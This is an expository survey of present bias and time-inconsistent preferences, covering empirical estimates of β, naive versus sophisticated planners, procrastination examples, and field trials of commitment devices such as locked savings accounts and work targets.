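In *Time consistency and stationarity*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that Halevy's argument relies on a hidden assumption. He imagines someone who likes an occasional glass of wine but not two days running. This person had none yesterday, will have none tomorrow, and will have some in nine days. They want wine today but not in ten days, so their preferences aren't stationary, yet on day 10 they will still agree they shouldn't have any. Their preferences also seem to violate time invariance, since they want wine now and won't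 want it on day 10, but only because the description "wine today" leaves out what they drank the day before.

Schwarz concludes that Halevy must be assuming that people's preferences about one date don't depend on what happens at other dates, though Halevy denies it. The logic connecting answers A, B and C doesn't need this assumption. But Schwarz is right that a difference between A and C needn't mean that someone's basic preferences have changed, as the example of the student with rent due shows.

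### How large and how common present bias is

*A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025), the largest recent review, combines 86 studies that estimate β. After correction for selective reporting, the average β is 0.938 for money (95% confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972) and 0.750 for other rewards (0.643 to 0.857). Present bias about effort, such as when to do a dull task, is stronger than for money but weaker than for things people consume.

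These values are much closer to 1 than the 0.5 in the example with 90 units. With β at 0.938, the average for money, the man would plan to spend 31.3, 29.4 and 29.4 but actually spend 31.3, 30.3 and 28.4, a small change. With β at 0.75, the average for other rewards, he would plan to spend 36, 27 and 27 but actually spend 36, 30.9 and 23.1, leaving about a seventh less for the last period than he intended.

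Estimates for money have moved towards 1 as evidence has accumulated. An earlier review, *Quasi-Hyperbolic Present Bias* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2021), put the average for money at 0.87 after a similar correction. Of its estimates for money, 57% showed significant present bias, 36% showed no significant bias, and 7% showed the opposite, a stronger preference for waiting when the earlier reward is immediate. University students were less present-biased than adults in general, so studies of students alone may understate present bias.

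In *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets*, Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2019) reviewed only experiments in which people divide an amount between two dates instead of choosing one payment or the other. They found average present-bias values of 0.98 to 0.99 for money and 0.88 to 0.91 for effort. Two of their three corrections for selective reporting left the effort figure between 0.90 and 0.93, but the third raised it to 0.99, statistically indistinguishable from no bias. This disagreement isn't surprising, because they had only 24 estimates for effort, from nine studies.

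Money is a poor test of present bias because people rarely consume it the moment they receive it. A strongly present-biased student with some savings can buy a good lunch today and still wait a week for the larger payment. Conversely, a student who distrusts the experimenter, or who would have to make a special trip to collect a later payment, may look present-biased without being so. An average near 1 for money therefore doesn't show that people are nearly consistent about food, rest or work.

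Experiments with effort avoid the problem of savings, because people can't save up an hour of typing as they can save money. Researchers can also ask people to choose in advance and again on the day, which tests consistency directly. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013) used this method in *Working Over Time* and found very little inconsistency in choices about money but considerably more present bias in choices about effort. Halevy objects that their participants made the advance choices about effort in a laboratory and the later ones online, so something other than the passage of time may have changed their answers.

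*Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money* (Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment in which people chose, on three consecutive days, how many typing tasks they would do at various rates of pay, either that day or on a later one. Everyone was paid on the third day. Estimates of β for effort ranged from 0.70 to 0.79, depending on the statistical model, while those for money ranged from 0.95 to 1.09 and did not differ significantly from 1. Only 115 people finished the experiment, but they made all their choices online, so a change of setting is unlikely to explain the result for effort.

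People may show less present bias when a choice might not count. Experimenters often have people make many choices and then carry out one at random, so each choice will probably have no consequences. Reddinger (2025), in *Temptation*, had workers divide 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, choosing first two days ahead and then again just before they started work. Their present bias was far greater when the choice was certain to count. If other experiments confirm this, many existing estimates of present bias for effort are too close to 1, the value that means no bias.

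These averages don't show how many people are present-biased. An average of 0.94 could mean everyone has a slight bias, or that a few people have a strong one and the rest have none. In Cerrone and colleagues' experiment, roughly as many people leaned towards later payments as towards immediate ones. Earlier studies that Halevy cites classified between 17% and 54% of people as less patient about the near future than about the distant future. In his own experiments, which checked whether students changed their minds, 32% of the first group and 37% of the second were less patient than they had planned to be, while 21% and 20% were more patient.

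## Planning with correct and mistaken forecasts of one's later choices

When a person's preferences are going to reverse, the outcome depends partly on whether he foresees the change. The potential addict in Peter Hammond's 1976 article on changing tastes first chooses whether to try a drug and, if he tries it, later chooses whether to stop or carry on. At the start, he would most like to try the drug and then stop. He would next prefer never to try it, and he ranks addiction last. Once he has tried the drug, though, he will prefer carrying on to stopping.

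| Planner | What he expects of himself | What he does | Rank of the result by his first preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | He will stop as planned | Starts and stays addicted | Third |
| Sophisticated | He would carry on | Never starts | Second |
| Resolute | He will stop because he planned to | Starts and stops | First |

The naive planner may know all about what the drug does to other people and still mispredict his own later choice. Projection bias can cause this mistake, since people who have never had a craving tend to underestimate how strong it is. The resolute planner does best by his initial preferences, but he must later do something he then likes less than the alternative. Philosophers disagree about whether that can be rational. Economists have mostly set that question aside and compared the naive planner with the sophisticated one.

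### Working backwards from the last choice

Strotz described the sophisticated planner's problem as finding the best plan among those he will actually follow, and called this consistent planning. Later economists turned it into a procedure:

1. Take the last choice first. For every situation the person could be in by then, work out what he would choose by the preferences he will have at that time.
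2. Cross out everything else. He won't do it, however much he would like to now.
3. Go to the choice before that. Judge each option by what it will lead to, given what is left, and by the preferences he will have at this earlier date.
4. Carry on until only today's choice remains, and make it by today's preferences.

The addict would carry on rather than stop at his last choice, so he rules out "try it and stop". His first choice is then between addiction and abstaining, and he abstains.

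Game theorists use the same method, called backward induction, for games between different people. Here the players are one person's successive selves, each controlling one decision. Shefrin calls the solution a Strotz–Pollak equilibrium, after Strotz and Robert Pollak, who corrected Strotz in 1968. No self has a reason to depart from it, given what the later selves will do.

Backward induction requires only a forecast of a planner's later choices, not the reasons her preferences will change. Suppose a student dislikes opera and knows that a music course would lead her to spend her money on opera tickets. If she judges those tickets by her present taste, consistent planning may lead her to avoid the course. In *Strategic Rationality*, Spohn says that a planner should first ask whether a later point of view is superior to her present one, inferior to it, or simply different. She should seek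 out superior points of view, which education usually produces, and guard against inferior ones, which brainwashing usually produces. This seems right about the student, but it requires a way of ranking points of view, and Spohn admits that providing one is most of the task.

### Reports, films and deadlines

O'Donoghue and Rabin showed in their 1999 article *Doing It Now or Later* that correctly forecasting one's later choices does not always help. Whether it does depends on whether the unpleasant part of an activity comes first or last.

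Suppose a man goes to the cinema every Saturday, and the next four films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to him. He has to write a report on one of those Saturdays and miss that day's film. The reward for the report comes later and is the same whichever Saturday he chooses, so only the missed film matters. His present bias, β, is 0.5, which means he counts any future film at half its value. He does not otherwise discount the future.

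Without present bias he would write the report in week 1 and miss the mediocre film. The table shows what he does with it.

| Week | Cost of writing now | Naive planner's alternative | Sophisticated planner's alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Week 2, which feels like 2.5, so he waits | Week 2, which feels like 2.5, so he waits |
| 2 | 5 | Week 3, which feels like 4, so he waits | Week 4, which feels like 6.5, so he writes |
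| 3 | 8 | Week 4, which feels like 6.5, so he waits | He would wait if he got this far |
| 4 | 13 | None, so he writes | |

The naive planner misses the best film. In weeks 1 and 2 he expects to write the report the following Saturday and still see that film. Only in week 3 does he knowingly give the film up, because missing it in a week's time seems a smaller loss than missing the great film now. The sophisticated planner also puts the report off once, but he writes it in week 2 because he knows that in week 3 he would choose the great film over the report and so miss the best one.

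Now suppose that he has no report to write but has a coupon for just one of the four films. The pleasure is immediate, but using the coupon means he can't see a better film later. Without present bias, he would wait for week 4.

| Week | Value of going now | Naive planner's alternative | Sophisticated planner's alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Week 4, which feels like 6.5, so he waits | Week 2, which feels like 2.5, so he goes |
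| 2 | 5 | Week 4, which feels like 6.5, so he waits | He would go, since week 3 feels like 4 |
| 3 | 8 | Week 4, which feels like 6.5, so he goes | He would go, since week 4 feels like 6.5 |

The naive planner skips the first two films because he wrongly believes he will hold out for the best one, then sees the great film in week 3. The sophisticated planner knows he would not wait past week 3, so he sees no point in waiting in week 2, and therefore none in week 1. He uses his coupon on the mediocre film. O'Donoghue and Rabin call doing something too soon "preproperation", the opposite of procrastination.

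In both examples the sophisticated planner acts earlier. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that when a task must be done exactly once, he never does it later than a naive planner with the same preferences. The naive planner is more optimistic about his future choices, so waiting always looks at least as good to him. Acting earlier offsets some of the planner's tendency to delay when costs come first, but it worsens his tendency to act too soon when rewards come first.

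It can even make him act earlier than a person with no present bias. In another of their examples, someone must write a paper on Friday night, Saturday or Sunday and miss the sport on television that day. The paper is worth 12 if she writes it on Friday and 18 if she writes it later, and the games on the three days are worth 3, 8 and 13 to her. Saturday is best, with a net value of 10. But a sophisticated planner with a β of 0.5 foresees that on Saturday she would put the paper off until Sunday, so she writes a worse one on Friday.

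A β of 0.5 is extreme, but a mild bias can do a lot of damage when it acts repeatedly. Suppose β is 0.9 and a chore takes 10 units of effort in week 1, rising by a tenth every week until a deadline in week 11. Each week, the planner weighs the effort of doing the chore next week at 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 times the effort of doing it now. The naive planner therefore keeps putting it off until the deadline, when it takes 25.9 units. The sophisticated planner does it in week 1. If the deadline were in week 12, he would do it in week 2, when it takes 11 units.

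With a prize instead of a chore, one that starts at 10 and grows by 10% each week until he takes it, the naive planner now does better than the sophisticated one. He waits until week 10 and gets 23.6. The sophisticated planner reasons backward from week 11, when the prize would be 25.9, and takes 10 in the first week.

O'Donoghue and Rabin prove the general version. If the size of any single cost or reward is limited, a small present bias can do serious harm only to naive planners when costs are immediate, and only to sophisticated planners when rewards are immediate. They don't claim that naive planners always do better when rewards are immediate, because a sophisticated planner who acts early may escape a later temptation followed by an even larger cost.

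These results depend on the person being unable to bind himself. If he could, the sophisticated planner would give the coupon to a friend with instructions not to return it before week 4, while the naive planner would see no need to.

### When a correct forecast changes nothing

Spending money differs from writing a report because a person can spend a little more or less in every period. Pollak found that naive and sophisticated planners with logarithmic utility spend exactly the same amount.

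Take again the man with 90 to spend over three periods, who weights them 1, 0.5 and 0.5. As a naive planner he spends 45, 30 and 15, though he meant to spend 45, 22.5 and 22.5. A sophisticated planner knows that he will divide whatever he saves in the ratio 2 to 1. If he spends c now, he will spend ⅔(90 − c) in the second period and ⅓(90 − c) in the third, so he maximises

ln c + 0.5 ln[⅔(90 − c)] + 0.5 ln[⅓(90 − c)]

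The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so this equals ln c + ln(90 − c) plus a constant. The fractions ⅔ and ⅓ appear only in the constant, so they make him less satisfied with his prospects but don't affect his best choice of c, which is 45. He too spends 45, 30 and 15.

The reason is that the division he foresees works like a tax on his savings. By his present weights, 45 split into 30 and 15 is only as good as about 42.4 split evenly. The tax gives him a reason to save less, because saving is less rewarding, and a reason to save more, because he will be poorer later. With logarithmic utility, the two reasons cancel out.

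With other utility functions, one planner can save more than the other. In *Who Saves More, the Naive or the Sophisticated Agent?*, Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper (2024) study the utility function c^(1−θ)/(1−θ), where a person with a higher θ dislikes uneven spending more. The logarithm is the case where θ is 1. They prove that the sophisticated planner saves a larger share of her wealth than the naive one if θ is above 1, and a smaller share if it is below 1. This holds for any number of periods and any pattern of discounting, except that the two save the same share if preferences are consistent or only two periods remain. For the man with 90, first-period savings are as follows.

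| θ | Naive planner saves | Sophisticated planner saves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30.0 | 27.9 |
| 1 | 45.0 | 45.0 |
| 2 | 52.7 | 53.0 |

The differences here are small, but Groneck and colleagues find they can be large over a longer life with plausible values of θ. They ask whether a government could increase saving by telling people about their own inconsistency, but this would reduce saving if θ is below 1. Their rule also fails when people face uncertain wages or can't borrow. In those cases, the amount a person saves today affects what fraction of it she will spend tomorrow, which a sophisticated planner can exploit and a naive one overlooks.

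In the logarithmic case, inconsistency is hard to detect from spending. A man who weighted the three periods 3, 2 and 1, and never changed his mind, would also spend 45, 30 and 15. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* (Selden and Wei, 2015) gives conditions under which naive and sophisticated planners choose the same plan and an unchanging utility function represents it. An economist who saw only the three amounts couldn't tell this man from the naive or the sophisticated planner. He could learn more by offering each of them a way to lock in an even split of the savings, because only the sophisticated planner would pay for it.

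Pollak also used logarithmic utility to show that Strotz had solved his problem incorrectly. Strotz had concluded that a consistent planner should act like an exponential discounter, using the rate he applies to the next moment. If so, two people who discounted the next moment equally would spend equally, even if one of them cared far more about the distant future. Pollak thought that a person who looks ahead must consider the whole future, and his example confirmed this. Tyson (2007), in *Management of a Capital Stock by Strotz's Naive Planner*, remarks that the early papers after Strotz dealt mostly with sophisticated planners because this part of his analysis needed correcting.

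### Ties, missing plans and plans that every self dislikes

Backward induction requires a definite prediction of what the last self will choose, which isn't always possible. In the coupon example, this happens if the last film is worth 16 instead of 13. In week 3 the great film is worth 8 and the best one feels like 8, so the man is indifferent. If he would wait in week 3, he also prefers to wait in weeks 1 and 2, and he sees the film worth 16. If he would go in week 3, he prefers to go in the earlier weeks too, as before, and he sees the film worth 3. Both plans are consistent. O'Donoghue and Rabin avoid the problem by assuming that an indifferent person acts at once, and they point out that exact ties are rare.

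A tie can matter even if it is only a possibility. Suppose a woman of 50 is deciding how much to leave in an account for herself at 60. She expects to spend it sensibly unless it reaches 50,000, when a sports car will start to tempt her. She wants to leave as much as she can, but she hates the idea of the car. If she would buy the car at exactly 50,000, she has no best choice, since 49,999 is better than 49,998, 49,999.50 is better still, and so on. If she would turn it down at that amount, her best choice is to leave 50,000.

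Settling ties in favour of the earlier self therefore seems sensible, but with more than two dates it may not be enough, because two earlier selves can want the same tie settled differently. Bezalel Peleg and Menahem Yaari published examples in 1973 in which Strotz's procedure finds no plan. Steven Goldman showed in 1980 that a consistent plan exists under quite general conditions if one can choose how each self settles its ties. This problem is minor in practice, because people do not make exact budgets ten years ahead and a little uncertainty about one's later choices smooths out the jump.

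Having several consistent plans is a more serious problem, because when there is no last date to reason back from, it can happen even without ties. Suppose a slice of cake gives a dieter 4 units of pleasure today and 6 of discomfort tomorrow, and β is 0.5. Today's slice is then worth 4 − 3 = 1, so eating cake every day is a consistent plan. But suppose he expects that if he eats a slice today, he will also eat one on each of the next three days and then stop again. Each of those later slices is worth 0.5 × (4 − 6) = −1 to him today, which brings the total value of eating today's slice to −2, so he abstains. Never eating cake is therefore also a consistent plan, because he expects one lapse to lead to more. If the diet had a known last day, he would eat cake on that day whatever he had done before. Abstaining the day before would then not prevent this, so he would eat cake on that day too,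 and so on back to the first day.

We therefore can't predict what the dieter will do just from knowing that he is sophisticated. We also need to know which of the plans he expects to follow, and the theory doesn't determine that.

Even when only one plan is consistent, every self may prefer a different one. The man with 90 spends 45, 30 and 15, but all his selves would prefer 40, 30 and 20. By his first-period weights the second plan is better because five more units in the last period, when he spends least, are worth more than five in the first, even at half weight. In the second period he spends the same amount and expects to have more later, and in the third he has more to spend. But he can't bring this plan about by saving more. If he spent 40 and saved 50, he would later divide the 50 into 33.3 and 16.7, which is worse by his first-period weights than the consistent plan. Shefrin gives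 the general result that, for hyperbolic discounters, some feasible plan is better than the consistent one by all the utility functions they will have over their lives.

Economists call such a plan Pareto-inefficient. When another plan is better for every self, we don't have to decide whose preferences count most, so this inefficiency is probably the strongest objection to treating consistent planning as the whole of rational planning. It doesn't show that the sophisticated planner has made an error, because he can't control his later selves and has no better choice today given what they will do.

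O'Donoghue and Rabin observe that the standard is also of limited use because it can't rank two plans if even one self out of hundreds disagrees. They prefer to judge plans by a long-run view that weights all periods equally, which requires deciding whose preferences count.

### A planner and many doers

Some economists think Strotz left out self-control itself. Shefrin and Thaler (1978), in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, compare two diners. One prefers fish at three in the afternoon and meat at dinner time. If he knows this and shops at three, it isn't obvious which he should buy. The other always orders too much in restaurants because he is hungry and can smell the kitchen. He would order the right amount if he phoned in his order at three, so he has a clear reason to do that. Both men's preferences change between afternoon and evening, but only the second regards his afternoon judgement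 as the correct one.

Strotz's theory does not include that difference, though Shefrin and Thaler notice that he relied on it when he called some commitments good and others bad. They add it by dividing the person into a series of "doers", one for each period, and a single "planner", who exists throughout. Each doer cares only about its own immediate satisfaction, while the planner cares about how satisfied all the doers are. Without restraint, the first doer would spend all 90. The planner is therefore much like a firm's owner whose employees have interests of their own, and can use similar methods, such as rules and incentives.

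In Shefrin and Thaler's model, a person can have conflicting desires at a single moment, such as wanting a cake and wanting not to eat it. This differs from Strotz's model, where a person disagrees with himself on different days but knows what he wants on any one day.

The two models sometimes predict different behaviour. In the game between selves, an option that no later self would take makes no difference, so a man who is sure he won't touch the biscuits in his cupboard has no reason to throw them out, unless resisting them takes effort. The way people label their money may also matter. Shefrin and Thaler later argued that people spend from a current account more readily than from savings set aside for something. A defender of the game-theoretic model can reply that pension money is harder to reach, and David Laibson argued in 1997 that people hold houses and pensions partly because they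 are hard to draw on. A better test would compare spending from two accounts that are equally easy to draw on, one of which is labelled "holiday".

In his 2025 survey of the evidence, Shefrin concludes that the two-system model fits better than the game between selves, both for what people do and for how they decide. In the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's terms, he says, the game-theoretic model assumes that people think slowly and deliberately, yet can do so quickly and without effort. It leaves out fast, automatic thinking, which temptation mostly works on. He adds that many "nudges", such as changing the default option, are aimed at fast thinking, so an economist who ignores it will misjudge how nudges affect people's welfare.

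Defenders have some good replies. Economists rarely claim that people consciously solve such games, only that they often behave as though they had. Critics also emphasize erratic results the game can produce, such as a person who spends less after becoming richer. According to Groneck and colleagues, Laibson and Peter Maxted showed in 2023 that these results disappear from a standard model of saving with uncertain income once each period is shorter than about two weeks. Such short periods fit Laibson's view that "now" is very short. A two-system theorist also has to specify how much effort it takes to resist each temptation, and can fit almost any behaviour by choosing those amounts after observing it.

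None of this answers the complaint that people don't think this way. Reasoning backwards through four Saturdays is hard, and few people have used a coupon on a film they didn't much like because they had worked out that they would give in later. But that is an objection to assuming perfect foresight, and a model can drop that assumption and still treat a person as a series of successive selves. How much foresight it should assume depends on how well people know their own present bias.

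### How well people know their own present bias

Tyson complains that economists came to assume sophistication largely because others had called it standard practice. Laibson's point about houses and pensions gives the assumption some support, but people buy houses to live in, and Tyson suggests that subsidised pension schemes may reflect the paternalism of employers and governments more than savers' desire to restrict their own later choices. O'Donoghue and Rabin think most people are partly aware of their bias. People pay for alcohol clinics and fat farms, which a naive planner would never do, yet they keep predicting that they will have more willpower tomorrow.

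Economists describe partial awareness with a second number, β̂, which is the present bias a person expects to have in future. A sophisticated planner's β̂ equals his β, and a naive planner's is 1. Someone in between may do no better than a naive planner. If the man with the report has a β of 0.5 but a β̂ of 0.7, he thinks he would write it in week 3, because 8 is less than 0.7 × 13. He therefore puts it off every week and misses the best film, as the naive planner does. If his β̂ is 0.6, he sees he would put it off in week 3, so he writes it in week 2.

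Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin measured both β and β̂ in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks* (2019). They asked people how many dull transcription tasks they would do at various wages, either immediately or on later dates, and had them predict what they would choose when a later date arrived. People agreed to less work when it was immediate, which gave a β of a little over 0.8. Their predictions gave a β̂ close to 1. Almost like naive planners, they expected to be about as willing to work on the day as they were in advance.

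Borrowers from a large American payday lender predicted their own choices much better. In *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?* (2022), Hunt Allcott and colleagues asked them how likely they were to borrow again within eight weeks. The average answer was about 70%, and about 74% of a comparison group borrowed again in that time. Only the quarter with the least experience of such loans clearly underestimated their likelihood of borrowing again. The 103 experts the researchers had asked beforehand expected the average borrower to be far too optimistic about avoiding another loan.

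A borrower may correctly forecast that she will take another loan without knowing that she is present-biased, simply because she expects another bill. To test for that knowledge, Allcott and colleagues offered borrowers a reward for staying out of debt and measured how much they thought it was worth. A person with consistent preferences values such a reward for the money she expects to get from it, while someone who expects to borrow against her own wishes also values the incentive it gives her not to borrow. The borrowers valued the reward at more than the money alone would justify, so many of them do seem to know that they are present-biased.

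The two results are compatible if people learn about their present bias slowly and one activity at a time. Payday borrowers find out every few weeks whether they have kept to their plan, and they pay a fee if they haven't. Transcribing was new to most of the people in the experiment, and a forecast that was wrong by a few tasks had little consequence for them. The better forecasts of experienced borrowers fit this explanation, but people who forecast badly may also stop borrowing for other reasons, which would leave better forecasters in the experienced group.

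If learning is the explanation, people should be most naive about choices they make only once or twice. Someone choosing a pension at 30 has been through many months in which she meant to save and didn't. She can learn a good deal from them about whether she will keep up her monthly payments, but almost nothing about whether she will still want the boat she is saving for when she is 70.

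## Binding oneself in advance and keeping to a plan by resolve

A saver who knows she tends to skip her pension payments can ask her employer to deduct them from her salary. Economists call this a commitment device, an arrangement that removes or penalizes an option that a later self would otherwise take.

Pettigrew describes a man who, at one o'clock, wants to spend five minutes on social media. He knows that once he logs on he will want to stay for thirty, and that afterwards he will wish he hadn't.

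| Time | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:00 | Five minutes | Staying off | Thirty minutes |
| 1:05, if he has logged on | Thirty minutes | Five minutes | Staying off |
| 1:31 | Five minutes | Staying off | Thirty minutes |

If he foresees this, he stays off, much as Hammond's potential addict never tries the drug. But at 12:59 he can install an app that will log him off after five minutes. Suppose that at 12:59 he values five minutes online at 10, staying off at 6 and thirty minutes at 2. The app lets him log on safely, which raises his result from 6 to 10, so he should install it if it costs less than 4. A naive planner expects to log off unaided, so he sees no use for the app and ends up with 2.

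The value of a lock to the man with 90 to spend over three periods depends heavily on his present bias. With a β of 0.5, he would pay up to 2.6 for it, the amount he loses by breaking his plan. With a β of 0.75, the average for rewards other than money, he would pay up to about 0.6, and with a β of 0.938, the average for money, only about 0.03. The lock's value shrinks much faster than the bias because small departures from the best plan do little harm.

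A lock can be valuable even against a mild bias if the bias acts repeatedly. The sophisticated planner who took a prize of 10 in the first week, instead of waiting for it to grow to 25.9, would give up more than half of the larger prize for a lock that made him wait.

### Savings accounts and work contracts

In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin tested whether people want such a lock. They worked with a small rural bank in the Philippines, which offered 710 randomly chosen clients a new account. Clients couldn't withdraw their money until they reached a date or a balance they had chosen, except for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move away from the area. The account paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary one, so the restriction was its only special feature.

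Of the 710 clients, 202 opened an account. Nearly half were saving for a celebration such as Christmas, and most bought a money box to which only the bank had the key. Women who had given present-biased answers in an earlier survey were more likely to open an account. The association was similar for men but not statistically significant.

After a year, average savings at the bank had risen by 411 pesos (about $8) more among clients offered the account than in a control group, a difference equal to about 80% of their initial savings. This average includes people who refused the account. Ashraf and colleagues estimated the gain for those who opened one at roughly 1,715 pesos. The account locked money in but did not make clients deposit more, and about half of the accounts received nothing after the opening 100 pesos.

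The bank's staff had also visited people at home to encourage them to save, which might have raised savings even without the lock. Ashraf and colleagues therefore gave a third group the same visit without offering the account. The difference in average savings between this group and those offered the account could have been due to chance. But clients offered the account were 5.6 percentage points more likely to have increased their savings at all, a result that a few large savers can't distort. The lock probably helped, but the study's estimate of how much is imprecise.

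A lock on savings can also attract people who merely like the idea of saving. It is harder to explain that way why workers would choose the contract that Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan (2015) tested in *Self-Control at Work*. For 13 months, they studied full-time data-entry workers in India, who earned a fixed rate for each field they entered correctly. The sample was 102 employees, according to J-PAL's *The Impact of Commitment Contracts on Workplace Productivity in India*, a summary by a research network that runs such trials. On random days, workers could choose their own target. They earned the usual rate if they reached it and half that rate if they fell short.

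Choosing a target could only lose a worker money unless it made her work harder, yet workers chose one 36% of the time. Doing so raised their output by about 6%, as much as an 18% rise in the pay rate would have.

Workers received their pay weekly, on a day that Kaur and colleagues assigned at random. Output was 8% higher on paydays than at the start of the pay week. Ordinary impatience can't easily explain this, because it would require a steady discount rate of about 4% a day, at which a payment a year away would be worth less than a millionth of its amount. Workers whose output rose most towards payday were more likely to choose targets. This link grew stronger with experience, which suggests that many workers first tried the targets and then kept using them if they helped.

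Workers were about equally keen to choose a target the evening before and on the morning itself. If present bias makes people want to bind themselves, they should have been keener the evening before. Kaur and colleagues suggest that workers held back in the evening because they didn't yet know how slow the network or their journey to work would be. When there was little uncertainty of this kind, workers did choose targets more often the evening before. The researchers thought of this explanation only after seeing the results, so it needs a separate test.

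### Commitments that fail and commitments nobody wants

A commitment device can make a person worse off if she underestimates her own bias. Suppose a woman agrees to pay into a savings plan every week. Each payment costs her 90 on the day and brings a later benefit of 100. If her β is 0.6, the benefit feels like 60, and she will pay only if skipping the payment brings an immediate penalty of more than 30. But she believes her β is 0.8, so she expects the benefit to feel like 80 and sets a penalty of only 11. She then skips the payment and loses the 11 as well. If she had known her true β, she would have set a penalty of 31 and saved. If she had been completely unaware of her bias, she would have refused the contract and kept the 11.

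John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, found something similar in another Philippine trial. It covered 913 households, according to a summary, also titled *When Commitment Fails*, by Innovations for Poverty Action, which ran the fieldwork. People could open an account with regular instalments and choose both the savings plan and the penalty for abandoning it. The offer raised average bank savings considerably, but 55% of those who opened an account defaulted, losing what the summary describes as one to two days' wages. John suggests that they had chosen penalties too weak to overcome their self-control problems. Some may instead have had a bad month, which can't be determined from a default alone. John also reviewed other commitment trials and found similar failure rates in many of them.

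Outside experiments, people rarely pay to restrict themselves. In his 2015 article *Why Don't Present-Biased Agents Make Commitments?*, David Laibson argues that even people with present bias often have good reason to refuse commitments, or think they do. Commitments take money and effort. People who underestimate their bias see little need for them. And a binding commitment holds even when the person has a good reason to break the plan. If a commitment gains a saver 10 in an ordinary year but costs her 40 in a year when she badly needs the money, she should refuse it if such years come more often than one in five. So the fact that most people refuse commitments is only weak evidence that they have no present bias.

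Equally, accepting a commitment is weak evidence of present bias. In *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2022), Mariana Carrera and colleagues offered gym members some contracts that paid only if they went often enough, and others that paid only if they went rarely enough. In each case, members could instead take the same money without conditions. About half of those who chose the contract for more visits also chose one for fewer visits. Hardly anyone can need protection against both exercising too little and exercising too much, so many of them must have misjudged the contracts or chosen carelessly. Demand for the contracts fell when the researchers gave members information that made them more aware of their own inconsistency.

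This finding weakens the evidence from the Philippine account more than the evidence from the Indian contracts. Opening an account cost clients little, a visitor had come to their home to recommend it, and half of them then ignored the account. In India, the workers who chose targets after months of practice were disproportionately those whose output also showed a self-control problem, and carelessness wouldn't produce that pattern.

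### What a choice between menus reveals

The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proposed a way to study commitment without assuming that preferences change. They look at how a person ranks menus, or sets of options she will choose from later. *Self-Control and the Theory of Consumption* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2002) starts from the observation that a standard chooser judges a menu by its best item, so adding items can never make it worse for her. Someone who prefers a shorter menu must therefore expect the extra items to do harm.

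A woman choosing a restaurant for this evening may prefer one that serves only salad to one that serves both salad and burgers. If she thinks the one serving both is no better than one that serves only burgers, she evidently expects to order the burger when both are available. If she thinks it is better than the one that serves only burgers, she expects to order the salad but to find it hard.

Gul and Pesendorfer show that, if her ranking of menus meets certain conditions, one formula represents it:

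W(menu) = max [U(x) + V(x)] − max V(x)

Here x is an item on the menu, U(x) is how good it would be if she had no other choice, and V(x) is how strongly it tempts her. She picks the item with the highest U + V, and the menu's value to her is that sum minus the V of the most tempting item available. If she eats the most tempting item, the two V terms cancel and she is left with its U. If she resists it, the difference between its V and the V of the item she eats is the utility she loses by exercising self-control. Let the salad have a U of 10 and a V of 0, and the burger a U of 4.

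| Menu | Value if the burger's V is 3 | Value if the burger's V is 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Salad only | 10 | 10 |
| Salad and burger | 7 (she orders salad) | 4 (she orders the burger) |
| Burger only | 4 | 4 |

The same idea can explain why the person who takes one apple today would wait for two if both dates were far off. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, people are tempted only by what they can consume at the moment of choice, so turning down an immediate reward takes self-control but turning down one due next month does not. The person's ranking of complete situations stays the same throughout.

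Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes*, apply the method to Strotz's consistent planner. This planner spends no effort resisting temptation, because each self takes what it prefers. For him, a menu made by combining two smaller ones is always exactly as good as one of them. A researcher can therefore learn from his choice of menu what he expects to do later, without asking him. The researcher can then check whether he was right by watching his later choices.

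Gul and Pesendorfer offer a second reading of the same behaviour. A woman can put her money in an account she can draw on at any time or in one that stays shut until next year. She chooses the second, because with the first she would spend the money now. On Strotz's reading, her preferences reverse, so the lock benefits her present self at the expense of the self who would have enjoyed spending the money. On Gul and Pesendorfer's reading, her preferences stay the same. She most wants the money out of reach. Her second choice is to have it within reach and spend it, and her last is to have it within reach and resist. The lock therefore makes her better off at every date by her own preferences.

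If the woman's tastes change, a tax that discourages early spending helps one of her selves and hurts another, so an economist assessing her welfare has to weigh the gain against the loss. If her tastes are constant, the economist only has to ask whether she would vote for the tax when the government introduces it.

The second reading also casts doubt on the barman test. The man who forbids wine in the morning and offers a tip for it in the evening may have thought all day that an incorruptible barman would be best, but that if he can get the wine, drinking it is better than sitting there resisting. The readings differ on whether he would be glad, even while offering the tip, to find that the barman couldn't be bribed.

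His choices can't show this, because by the evening he can no longer choose which kind of barman he has. Gul and Pesendorfer themselves prove that self-control preferences can produce behaviour so close to that of Strotz's planner that no one could distinguish the two from a finite set of choices. One would have to rely on what people say, or on indirect signs. For example, when 110 of the Philippine accounts with a chosen date matured, the owners of 109 left the money in. This fits the view that they had been content with the lock all along, but they may not have got round to withdrawing the money.

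### Directives for treatment during illness

Some people with bipolar disorder want to bind themselves in advance of manic episodes, during which they may spend ruinously or take dangerous risks while feeling entirely well. Between episodes, they may write a self-binding directive, a document that asks doctors to treat them during a future episode even if they refuse at the time.

*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (2021), by Tania Gergel and colleagues, reports a survey of people in the United Kingdom who said they had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder. Of the 565 who explained their views in writing, 463 (82%) endorsed self-binding directives, 37 were ambivalent and 65 rejected them. Among those in favour, 89% said that their thinking becomes distorted when they are unwell. Those against raised practical problems and human rights concerns,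 and some argued that their thinking during an episode is valid.

The respondents had volunteered for an online survey and may not represent everyone with the diagnosis. Most were presumably well when they answered, and might have answered differently during an episode. Still, they were better placed to judge than most people who bind themselves, because many had been through several episodes and knew both what they wanted during one and what they thought of it afterwards.

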